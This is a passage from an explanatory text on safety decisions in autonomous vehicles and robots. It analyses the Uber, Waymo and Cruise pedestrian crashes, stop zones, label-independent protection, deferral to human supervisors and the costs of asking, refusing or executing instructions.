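On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. This account follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

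The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. The 49-year-old woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table shows how the system labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
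| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly in its way |

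The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It treated objects labelled "other" as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the system assumed that the object would follow its lane like ordinary traffic.

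At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the system detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, to check that the hazard was real and give the operator time to take over, but did not alert the operator. After that second, the system still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake hard just to reduce a collision's severity, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

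The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that her failure to monitor the road and the system was the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

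### How the design broke the decision rule

The SUV could have avoided this crash without a perfect classifier. A car should avoid hitting a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, so the uncertainty between those labels mattered much less than where the object was going. The woman's positions showed her path fairly clearly. She was in the left-turn lanes 5.6 seconds before impact, entering the next lane at 3.9 seconds and partly in the SUV's lane at 1.5 seconds.

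A sequential test accumulates evidence, but the system discarded her history and started over each time it gave her a new label, even though her earlier positions were just as informative as before. A better planner would have kept those positions and given some probability to each label.

Treating an unknown object as static was also a strong assumption. When the system could not tell what an object was, it should have allowed for several possible movements, including crossing the road. But the design did not include crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The system could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The design in effect set the base rate of these crossings close to zero, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way.

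The system also recognised the emergency 0.9 seconds too late to stop in time. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. With this gradual build-up, the stopping formula gives a distance of roughly 41 metres from about 44 mph, so the system had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact.

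A human driver could have braked harder. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, which ended 243 feet (74 metres) from the impact. This figure seems cautious because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left before impact, even though a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed. At the 0.92 g measured on that road, the SUV needed only about 70 feet to stop, so the driver would have had about 2.7 seconds to begin braking.

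The one-second pause gave the system another look, but too late. Uber feared that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently, and it had some reason to. Between September 2016 and March 2018, it recorded 37 crashes and incidents while its vehicles were driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind, though the figures don't show how many of these followed a needless stop. But during the pause, the SUV travelled almost 19 of the 22 metres that separated it from the woman.

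The rule against braking to reduce severity was an even clearer mistake. It amounts to a loss table that assigns every collision the same loss, whatever the speed. The next table shows the estimated effect of braking from 1.2 seconds onwards, based on the recorded speeds and Monfort and Mueller's curve for an average pedestrian.

| Response at 1.2 seconds | Impact speed | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
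| What happened | 39 mph | 30% |
| Braking at once, with the limits of the time | 35 mph | 16% |
| Braking at once, with the faster build-up Uber later allowed | 23 mph | 2% |

At $14.2 million per death, the difference between the first and last rows is worth about $4 million. Even if a needless emergency stop cost $5,000, braking immediately would have had a lower expected cost than waiting whenever the chance of a real collision was above about 1 in 800. These estimates are rough, but no plausible correction to them would justify waiting.

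### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them nine months later with a redesigned system. The new system kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it braked even when that could only make a crash less severe. Its braking force could also build up four times as fast.

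Uber also began leaving the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking on during automated driving. It had previously disabled both, partly because their radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its standard braking system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

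In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking in time. This result is less convincing because Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid. Uber also reported that removing the pause did not increase false alarms, but this evidence is limited because the new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph compared with 45 mph before. At 25 mph the braking distance is less than a third as long, so the system can decide much later whether to brake.

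### When the person is not yet visible

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then ran into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, which had no passengers, was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

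Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the company's system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB has not published an impact speed. If Waymo's account is right, neither the classifier nor the braking was the obvious weakness. Looking again at the SUV from the same position would not have revealed the girl sooner, because she was behind it.

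The car had evidence that a child might appear. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, noted in opening its own investigation that the crash happened within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. These conditions raise the base rate of children appearing, so a planner could use them before any sensor detected the girl.

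A planner can set a lower speed in advance when the base rate is high. The table is based on the assumptions that Waymo's figures are exact and that the car starts braking at the same place and with the same force in every case.

| Speed before braking | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops before contact |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph |

On these assumptions, a car braking from below about 16 mph would have stopped in time. Above that, the contact speed rises steeply. The contact speed in the last row is probably too low, because a faster car also travels farther before its brakes act.

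Slowing down costs little in comparison. Passing a 50-metre row of cars at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about 4.6 seconds longer, which is worth less than three cents at $20 an hour. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a child runs out from such a row at the wrong moment, and the lower speed would prevent the collision. Slowing down is then worthwhile if a collision would cost more than about $2,600. The real chance is unknown, but it would have to be extremely small for 17 mph to be the better choice. Moving further from the parked cars, where the lane allows it, would also let the sensors see into the gaps earlier.

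Waymo has also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The figure comes from the company's own model, which appears to compare how quickly each driver would brake in the same situation. It therefore doesn't show whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly beside a school queue.

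It is also unclear whether the car broke a speed limit. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, which is possible but not established by the published figures. The car had recently turned left from a stop sign and could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph in the distance available.

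The two agencies also describe the traffic differently. NHTSA places the girl behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign. The difference could affect the base rate a planner uses, since it might predict that children will get out of double-parked cars but not out of cars in a queue.

According to Blad, NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars should behave in and around school zones (especially at drop-off and pick-up times), whether they keep to posted speed limits, and how the car responded after the impact. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and decides which speed limit applies, among other questions reproduced in a reply from the company. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings on 3 March. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned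 the NHTSA investigation again on 9 November but reported no outcome.

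## Protection that does not depend on the label

Label-independent protection responds to any object in a zone, whatever class the system assigns to it, so it still works if the classifier repeats its mistake on a second look. A bumper that cuts the power at first touch works this way, as does a laser scanner that stops a robot when anything comes within half a metre. Neither has to distinguish a worker from a branch, so both also stop the robot for branches.

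### Stop zones and separation distance

In a common arrangement, the robot slows down when something enters an outer zone and stops when something enters an inner one. Engineers can calculate the required size of the inner zone with a method called speed and separation monitoring, which aims to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. The contact limits for robot arms, by contrast, allow a touch if it is gentle enough.

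Kim and colleagues, whose soldering robot works without a fence, use this formula, based on ISO/TS 15066:

S = (v_h + v_r) × t_r + v_h × t_s + b + C + z

S is the distance at which the robot must begin to stop. The person moves at speed v_h and the robot at v_r. The system takes time t_r to react, and the robot then takes time t_s and distance b to stop. C is a margin for how far someone may reach in before the sensor responds, and z allows for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

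Kim and colleagues assume that a person moves at 2 metres per second, that the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and that the arm then stops in 0.01 seconds. The person covers 22 centimetres in that time. A part of the arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres before it starts to brake. The braking distance adds 0.5 centimetres, the margin 21 and the position errors 5.1, for a total of about 54 centimetres.

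A hundredth of a second is a very short stopping time. If the arm needed 0.3 seconds to stop, the distance would be about 1.2 metres, mostly because the person would have more time to approach.

On the production line, Kim and colleagues used fixed zones. The stop zone covered the robot's whole working area, and the slow zone extended 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table. Ten times a second, a neural network used lidar data to predict which 5-centimetre cells contained something other than the robot. If it predicted that more than 0.1% of the stop zone was occupied, the robot stopped. If only the slow zone passed that threshold, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed.

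That trigger is less sensitive than it sounds. The stop zone measures 0.9 by 1.65 by 0.75 metres and contains 8,910 cells, so the robot stops when at least nine seem occupied. Nine cells have a volume of about 1.1 litres. A forearm would probably stop the robot, but a couple of fingers probably wouldn't.

The network learned about obstacles from simulated boxes of random sizes. It has no category for people, so it can't mistake a person for another kind of object, but it can still mistake a person for empty space. To reduce false alarms, Kim and colleagues also trained it on less than eight minutes of recordings of the robot working with nobody nearby, in which every cell counted as empty.

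The paper describes the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and states that certification would require more rigorous validation. Even if the monitor missed nobody during the production run of five hours and ten minutes, the rule of three would support only a claim of fewer than about 0.6 failures an hour.

A fixed stop zone can be wasteful for a robot with a long reach, because it has to cover everywhere the arm might go. Kim and colleagues also tried spheres that are centred on the parts of the arm and grow as it speeds up. When they replayed their recordings, the spheres added 11% to production time, compared with 9% for the fixed zones and 23% for the simple laser rule.

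### What a crude rule costs

A rule can avoid missing people by stopping for nearly everyone. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured how many needless stops this causes. They placed simulated robots in public videos of pedestrians, in which other researchers had marked people's positions on the ground. Each robot was a stationary disc with a radius of 30 centimetres. Because the robots were simulated, the study doesn't show whether a real one would have avoided a collision.

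The rule uses only sideways distance, which is how far a person is to the left or right of the robot from the camera's point of view. It doesn't use depth, which a single camera can't measure directly. The sideways distance can't be longer than the true distance, just as one side of a right-angled triangle can't be longer than the hypotenuse. If the positions are exact, the robot therefore stops for everyone who is too close. It also stops for everyone else in the same strip of ground, however far in front of or behind the robot they are.

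If people spread out evenly over a scene of depth D, the share of stops that are justified is roughly

π × (τ + R) / (2D)

where τ is the clearance at which the robot should stop and R is its radius. With a clearance of 0.5 metres and a scene 10 metres deep, about 13% of the stops would be justified.

Taiwo and Ekechi first tested the rule on the marked positions of 898 pedestrians, so sensor error did not affect the results. The rule missed no danger in any of the three scenes, at any of four clearances between 0.3 and 1 metre. But only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were justified, and the robots spent 22% to 52% of the time stopped with nobody inside the clearance.

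They then replaced the marked positions with estimates from a camera-based person detector. The detector had a recall of 0.43 in the Zara01 scene and 0.26 in the Hotel scene. The table gives results for a clearance of 0.5 metres, using the most accurate of their three methods for locating people. "Missed danger" is the share of dangerous moments in which the rule let the robot proceed.

| Scene | Rule | Missed danger | Justified stops |
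|---|---|---|---|
| Zara01 | Sideways distance | 38.8% | 17.4% |
| Zara01 | Full distance | 56.7% | 64.5% |
| Zara01 | Full distance with an error margin | 37.9% | 27.3% |
| Hotel | Sideways distance | 70.6% | 16.8% |
| Hotel | Full distance | 77.5% | 63.8% |
| Hotel | Full distance with an error margin | 65.2% | 19.6% |

The error margin is twice the estimated standard deviation of the person's position. With this margin, the full-distance rule missed slightly less danger than the sideways rule, and a smaller share of its stops were unnecessary. This worked only because the position estimates were fairly good. With the least accurate estimation method, the same margin multiplied the rate of unnecessary stops by 2.4 to 3.3.

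Undetected people were the main source of missed danger. Under the plain full-distance rule in Zara01, 33.0 of the 56.7 percentage points of missed danger came from moments when the system had no position for the person, and the other 23.7 came from wrong positions. In Hotel, missing positions accounted for 64.2 of the 77.5 points.

The recall figures are a poor guide to how well a robot would detect people with its own camera, because the study's cameras looked down from above and Taiwo and Ekechi had not trained the detector for such views. But the study is good evidence against making a protective layer depend on a person detector. The layer can instead use a lidar or a bumper, which can trigger a stop without identifying an obstacle as a person.

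### Letting the classifier relax a stop

A layered design can limit needless stops. A simple protective layer stops the robot for any object, and a classifier may relax that stop only when it has strong evidence that the object isn't a person.

If a robot needs a positive report of "branch" before it may move, it stays still when the camera freezes or the detector misses a worker. A robot that stops only when its classifier reports a person will keep driving under the same faults. Permission to move should also expire after a fraction of a second, so that an old "branch" report can't keep the robot moving after the software has crashed.

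In the orchard example, the detector that failed to outline 5% of people added about 1,000 units of expected loss per 1,000 shapes. If a lidar layer finds 50 solid regions that the detector has not outlined, including all of the missed people, and the machine slows down for each, the expected loss falls to about 100 units. Half of that comes from passing people slowly and half from slowing for branches. The layer would still miss a worker so deep in the leaves that the lidar registers only foliage.

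Keeping the protective layer simple makes its reliability easier to demonstrate. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, a 2019 thesis, includes a risk assessment for a large orchard robot. The robot's safety controls needed Performance Level d or e, the two highest grades in the standard ISO 13849-1, depending on how much contact it had with untrained people. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, and level e means fewer than one in ten million. A maker would struggle to demonstrate either level for a neural network by testing it on images.

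The thesis proposes several kinds of sensors and algorithms that check one another. One algorithm triggers an emergency stop whenever enough measured points fall inside a set volume around the machine. For lidar data, this check is simple enough to run on a microcontroller, a small processor with little software that could fail. The proposed person detectors can also trigger a stop.

A machine that has to push through foliage also needs a way to cancel a stop. The thesis cites roboticist Peter Corke's suggestion that an agricultural robot could avoid anything it does not classify as crop or as part of the normal surroundings. This is close to the layered design, because the robot avoids unfamiliar objects by default. It could still classify a worker as crop, so the evidence for "branch" has to be as strong as before.

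### Branches within reach

A machine that stopped for every object would hardly move in an orchard. The orchard machine takes half a second to react and another second to brake from one metre per second. With the walking speed and margins that Kim and colleagues use, the formula gives a stop zone of 4.3 metres. Halving the machine's speed reduces the zone to 2.6 metres, but even the smaller zone would almost always contain a branch.

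The maker can shape the zone to leave out the places where branches normally grow. This works best in kiwifruit orchards, where the vines form a roof and the space below contains only scattered trunks and posts. In rows of upright trees, the zone could cover the alley where the machine drives. It would protect a worker standing in the alley, but not the one in the running example, who is among the branches.

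Stopping only the cutter is quicker than stopping the whole machine, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the blade stops in another 0.2. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in that time, and the margins bring the required distance to about 86 centimetres. The blade has to touch branches to cut them, so it can't stop for everything that comes that close.

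A guard around the blade also protects people however the robot labels them. If its opening is three centimetres wide, thin branches fit through, but a wrist or a head doesn't. Fingers still fit, so the guard makes an accident less severe but doesn't rule it out.

The guard also reduces how much evidence the classifier must supply. If it cuts the penalty for continuing towards a person from 10,000 to 1,000, and the penalty for slowing down towards one from 500 to 50, the machine may keep its speed when the chance of a person is up to about 0.11% instead of 0.0105%. To show that the chance is that low, the maker needs about 2,850 recorded shapes with no person among them instead of 28,500, so a bent metal guard may be more useful than a much better classifier.

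### Making people easier to tell apart

The grower can also make people easier for the sensors to detect. The kiwifruit project required everyone near its robot to wear a high-visibility vest with reflective strips. The robot's lidar measured the strength of each reflection on a scale from 0 to 255, with values above 100 reserved for reflective materials like these. The software used those values to locate the strips. The robot slowed down if a strip was inside a large volume around it, and made an emergency stop if one was inside a smaller volume.

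In early trials, people walked up to the robot in vests or threw vests at it as it moved, and it stopped in all 50 attempts. The researchers also drove it around an orchard and recorded more than 20,000 lidar frames with no false detections of a vest. By comparison, a neural network that detected people in the same lidar's distance data had a recall of 89% and a precision of 86%. Most of its false alarms came from one rubbish bin that was missing from its training data, and most of the rest came from kiwifruit trunks.

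The vest detector has a limited range because a narrow strip can fall between two laser beams. For a strip of width w and beams separated by an angle α, the lidar is sure to detect it up to a distance of about

r = w / (2 × tan(α / 2))

Up to 3.6 metres away, beams 0.8 degrees apart are close enough together that at least one should hit a 5-centimetre strip on a vest. The robot needs at most 1.4 metres to stop, which leaves 2.2 metres for a person walking towards it. In tests, the detector found every vest within 4 metres but missed some beyond that.

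A reflection is a strong reason to stop, but its absence is only weak evidence that nobody is there. Suppose 95% of people near the orchard machine wear vests and leaves hide the reflective strips on a fifth of those vests. Then about 24% of people produce no reflection. For a typical shape, the lack of a reflection lowers the chance that it is a person from 0.2% to about 0.05%, so the machine should still slow down.

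Restricting access lowers the base rate. If a fence and locked gates reduced it to 1 in 5,000, the lack of a reflection would lower the chance of a person to about 0.005%, and the machine could keep its speed. But this assumes that the people who still get in are as likely to wear vests as the workers were, and they may be children or visitors who climbed the fence. If 80% of them produced no reflection, the chance would be about 0.016%, and the machine should slow down.

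Using several detectors together can reveal that someone is breaking the rules. The thesis suggests triggering a stop if another detector finds a person within four metres but the lidar finds no vest. It also mentions Corke's suggestion to use radar to detect objects through vegetation, which might help with the worker whose strips are hidden by leaves.

Some table saws detect skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and a finger changes that signal because skin conducts electricity better than dry wood. A brake then stops the blade within milliseconds, which usually destroys the brake and often the blade. Some electric pruning shears also stop or reopen their blades when they detect electrical contact with skin.

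A false trigger on such a saw costs more than a needless stop but much less than an injury. Suppose it ruins $150 worth of parts, and losing a finger is a hundredth as bad as dying. At the official US figure of $14.2 million per death, the lost finger costs $142,000. The brake should then fire whenever the chance of skin contact is above about 0.1%, and even 900 false triggers for every finger saved would be worth the money. The parts price and the one-hundredth are assumptions, but the brake would still be worthwhile if either were off by several times, as long as false triggers were reasonably rare.

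A pruning robot would have more trouble with this method, because fresh branches are wet and also conduct electricity. If the robot made 5,000 cuts a day and one in 1,000 set off the brake, it would destroy $750 worth of parts daily. If the blades sprang open instead, the robot would lose only a few seconds each time. Skin sensing also works only on contact, and a thick glove may delay the signal until the blade has done damage.

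### The Cruise crash

A robot's response to a collision may continue after it stops. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human-driven Nissan first hit the woman in a crosswalk, which she had entered against the signal, and threw her into the taxi's lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the investigators' timelines. The table lists the main events by time relative to when the taxi hit her.

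| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The taxi's system correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The system commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the system registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
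| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The Cruise robotaxi's label-independent protection worked at first, but too late to avoid hitting the woman. The system was losing track of her as a pedestrian, but it still detected "occupied space" ahead and braked in case this was a person. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, label changes had erased the pedestrian's history. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that by Exponent's own analysis, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided her completely.

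The taxi moved a second time because its system mislabelled the collision. Much of the woman's body was too close for the lidar to detect, and the system mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. It therefore began to pull over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, this only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Pulling over was the worst available response with a woman under the taxi's wheels, though it may be sensible after a scrape with another car because it clears the lane. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system never classified them after the collision. The taxi stopped early only because her body was making a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

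### Choosing a fallback

When the taxi stopped, the possible explanations still included a side impact and a person underneath it. Suppose that after a side impact, staying in the lane would cost $50 more than pulling over, including the risk of another collision. Pulling over with a person underneath would drag them and add a serious injury, valued at $1.42 million if it is a tenth as bad as a death. Pulling over then has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a person underneath is below about 1 in 28,000.

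The real chance was much higher, because the system had lost track of a pedestrian directly in front of the taxi about two seconds earlier. It would have needed strong evidence that she was somewhere else before moving the taxi, and an estimate of the most likely type of collision was not enough.

This gives a test for any fallback action: it must be acceptable for every object that is still possible. If K is the set of those objects and L(a, k) is the cost of fallback a when the object is k, then

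L(a, k) ≤ the highest acceptable cost, for every k in K

The robot may remove an object from K only when the object's probability is too low to affect the choice of fallback. If K held only the robot's best guess, Cruise's pullover would have passed the test. But the robot must be able to remove some objects, because otherwise it could never move again after touching a branch.

"Stop" is too vague to test on the orchard machine because its wheels, arm and blade can each do something different. The next table compares four fallbacks for when the machine has touched something it can't identify.

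| Fallback | A branch in the blades | A worker's arm in the blades | A worker under the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the cut, then stop | Harmless | Cuts deeper | Leaves them trapped |
| Pull the arm back | May tear the branch | May tear the wound | Makes little difference |
| Reverse the wheels | May tear the branch | May tear the wound | May drag them or run over them again |
| Open the blades and hold everything else still | Harmless | Releases the arm | Leaves them trapped, but adds no new injury |

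Opening the blades and holding still is the best choice in this table. It doesn't free a worker under the machine, but no automatic movement can be relied on to do that safely. People nearby need a way to lift the machine or release its brakes by hand.

Holding still can also be dangerous. A robot arm that locks its joints may keep someone pinned against a trunk, and a machine on a slope may roll if cutting the power also releases its brakes. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train. The maker therefore has to check that each fallback is safe for the location as well as for the object.

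If no fallback is acceptable in every case, the robot can choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad, as with the sets of possible classes described earlier. But the maker should treat the lack of an acceptable fallback as a design fault that changes to the robot may fix. For example, joints that people can push apart by hand would make holding still much safer for someone pinned against a tree.

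The robot also needs a rule for when it may move again. Cruise's taxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. The company's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that any further movement should at least have required the staff's approval.

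## Asking a supervisor and warning bystanders

Requiring a supervisor's approval before a robot moves protects people only if the supervisor answers correctly and in time. Handing the decision to a human is called deferral, and a designer can treat it as one more row in the loss table.

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should refuse to name a character and leave it to a person. Suppose correct answers cost nothing, all mistakes cost the same, and a refusal costs less than a mistake. The machine should then refuse whenever

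probability of the most likely class < 1 − (cost of refusing / cost of a mistake)

If the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 4 for a refusal, the machine should name the character only when it is at least 96% likely to be right.

This formula doesn't suit the orchard, where some mistakes are much more serious than others. Under a 96% rule, the machine would drive at full speed past a shape with a 1% chance of being a person, without asking a supervisor. The machine should use the expected-cost rule instead.

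### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the orchard machine stops, asks its supervisor and waits, at a cost of 4. At the earlier rate of six seconds to a unit, that is 24 seconds. If the supervisor answers "person", the machine stays stopped, which costs 10 more. If the answer is "branch", it continues at full speed. The supervisor never takes a branch for a person but misses a share m of the people. The expected cost of asking is then

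4 + p × [10 × (1 − m) + 10,000 × m]

With a miss rate of 1%, the expected loss from asking is 4 + 109.9p, where p is the chance that the obstacle is a person. Asking has a lower expected loss than slowing down when p is above about 0.77%, and a lower expected loss than stopping when p is below about 5.5%. With a miss rate of 5%, asking is never the best action, because the expected loss from sometimes continuing at full speed after a wrong answer of "branch" is greater than the loss that asking avoids. Asking can be the best action only if the miss rate is below about 3.2%.

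That result depends heavily on what the machine does after it is told "branch". The last column of the table shows what happens if it continues slowly instead.

| People the supervisor misses | Asking is best between, if "branch" means full speed | Asking is best between, if "branch" means going slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61% and 60% | 0.82% and 56% |
| 1% | 0.77% and 5.5% | 0.82% and 36% |
| 3% | 1.6% and 1.9% | 0.84% and 21% |
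| 5% | Never | 0.86% and 15% |
| 10% | Never | 0.91% and 8.6% |

Going slowly after the supervisor answers "branch" adds one unit of loss for each branch, but it makes the supervisor's mistakes far less dangerous. It is also usually the right choice given the probabilities. If a shape had a 2% chance of being a person and the supervisor misses 1% of people, the chance after "branch" is still about 0.02%. The machine may keep its speed only if that chance is below 0.0105%, so it should treat the answer as strong evidence but still slow down.

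Asking saves little for the 200 doubtful shapes among the earlier 1,000, each of which has a 1% chance of being a person. With a miss rate of 1%, asking costs 5.10 per shape and slowing down costs 5.99. The waiting cost of 4 covers only the machine's time. If the supervisor earns $20 an hour and spends all 24 seconds on the question, the supervisor's time adds about 1.3 units, and slowing down becomes the better choice. Asking is much more useful for a shape with a 2% to 5% chance of being a person, where the machine would otherwise have to stop.

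### Cases that suit the supervisor

A robot that asks its supervisor whenever its classifier is uncertain may ask questions that the supervisor can't answer either. For example, leaves that hide a worker from the camera also hide him from a supervisor viewing its image.

Suppose two shapes each have a 2% chance of being a person. One is in deep shade, where the supervisor misses 0.5% of people, and the other is behind leaves, where the supervisor misses 10%. If the machine resumes full speed when the supervisor answers "branch", asking has an expected loss of 5.2 for the shaded shape and 24.2 for the one behind leaves. The machine should ask about the shaded shape and stop for the other, even though its classifier assigns both the same probability.

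Researchers have since developed methods, usually called "learning to defer", that learn this difference from data. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed one in 2018, and in 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a training objective with firmer mathematical guarantees. The system learns from recorded human answers and the correct labels, so it can defer where the human is likely to do better. The drawback for a robot maker is that someone has to collect those answers, including enough about real people in awkward places. The recorded answers may also stop being a good guide to the supervisor's judgment when a different supervisor takes over or the same one gets tired.

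The supervisor's time is limited too. *Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019) simulates a team of ten robots searching for objects with one human to help. Each robot can accept its own detection or ask the human, with a penalty for asking that rises with its place in the queue. In one condition, the penalty for a mistake is 30, the robots' sensors are right 70% of the time, and the penalty for asking is 1.5 times the place in the queue. Trusting the sensor then has an expected penalty of 9, the same as asking for help from sixth place. A robot that minimises its expected penalty would stop joining the queue at that point.

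Jiang and Wang wanted the robots to choose more as people do, so they also used a model of regret, which gives a large avoidable loss more weight than its probability alone would justify. Those robots formed a longer queue, with seven waiting at one point. The simulated human is always right, though, so the results don't show how a queue of that length would affect a person's accuracy.

In the orchard, a machine that is second in line for the supervisor, and so waits twice as long, should ask only if the chance of a person is between about 1.6% and 7.2%, even if it moves slowly after the supervisor answers "branch". A machine that is third in line should never ask, because the loss from waiting is 12, compared with 10 for simply stopping. A grower who adds machines without adding supervisors therefore benefits less from each machine's ability to ask.

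### A robot that can also refuse

*CATWAY*, a November 2026 paper by Erik Derner, applies the same reasoning to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. It concerns what a person has told the robot to do, not what the robot sees, so its results don't measure how well a robot would handle a half-hidden worker. But it is a rare example of deriving a robot's questions from explicit penalties and testing the outcome.

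An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it. The operator sets the penalties that the robot uses to choose among these responses.

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the chance that it is unsafe is below about 5.3%, refuses when that chance is above 60%, and asks in between. Raising the penalty for an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 lowers the first threshold to about 1% and leaves the second unchanged, so a more cautious operator's robot asks more often but does not refuse more often.

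Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a higher penalty than asking about a clear one because the person may insist. The penalty of 2 fits a robot that carries out a confirmed unsafe instruction one time in 20. Confirming an unsafe instruction is the counterpart of the supervisor wrongly answering "branch" in the orchard. After the reply, the robot decides again whether to execute the instruction or refuse. To test this, Derner scripted replies in which the person confirms an unsafe instruction with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."

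Three small language models supplied the probabilities, each with and without a short reasoning step. The method prompts a model ten times to classify the instruction, then combines those votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. On household instructions the average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for an unguarded robot and for models that Derner prompted to choose an action directly. The method also did better than a prompt that stated the penalties. In new settings its penalty was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, though it was never significantly higher. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, which by the rule of three supports a claim that it would execute fewer than about 2% of such instructions. Derner chose the family of methods to compare after seeing test results, so an independent test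 may be less favourable.

For two of the six configurations, a robot that relied on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction. If all ten answers are "clear" but the software still assigns a probability of about 4% to each of the other three conditions, in case the model is wrong, executing has an expected penalty of about 1.17 and asking has a penalty of 1. The robot therefore asks every time, however clear the instruction is.

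### The school bus in Austin

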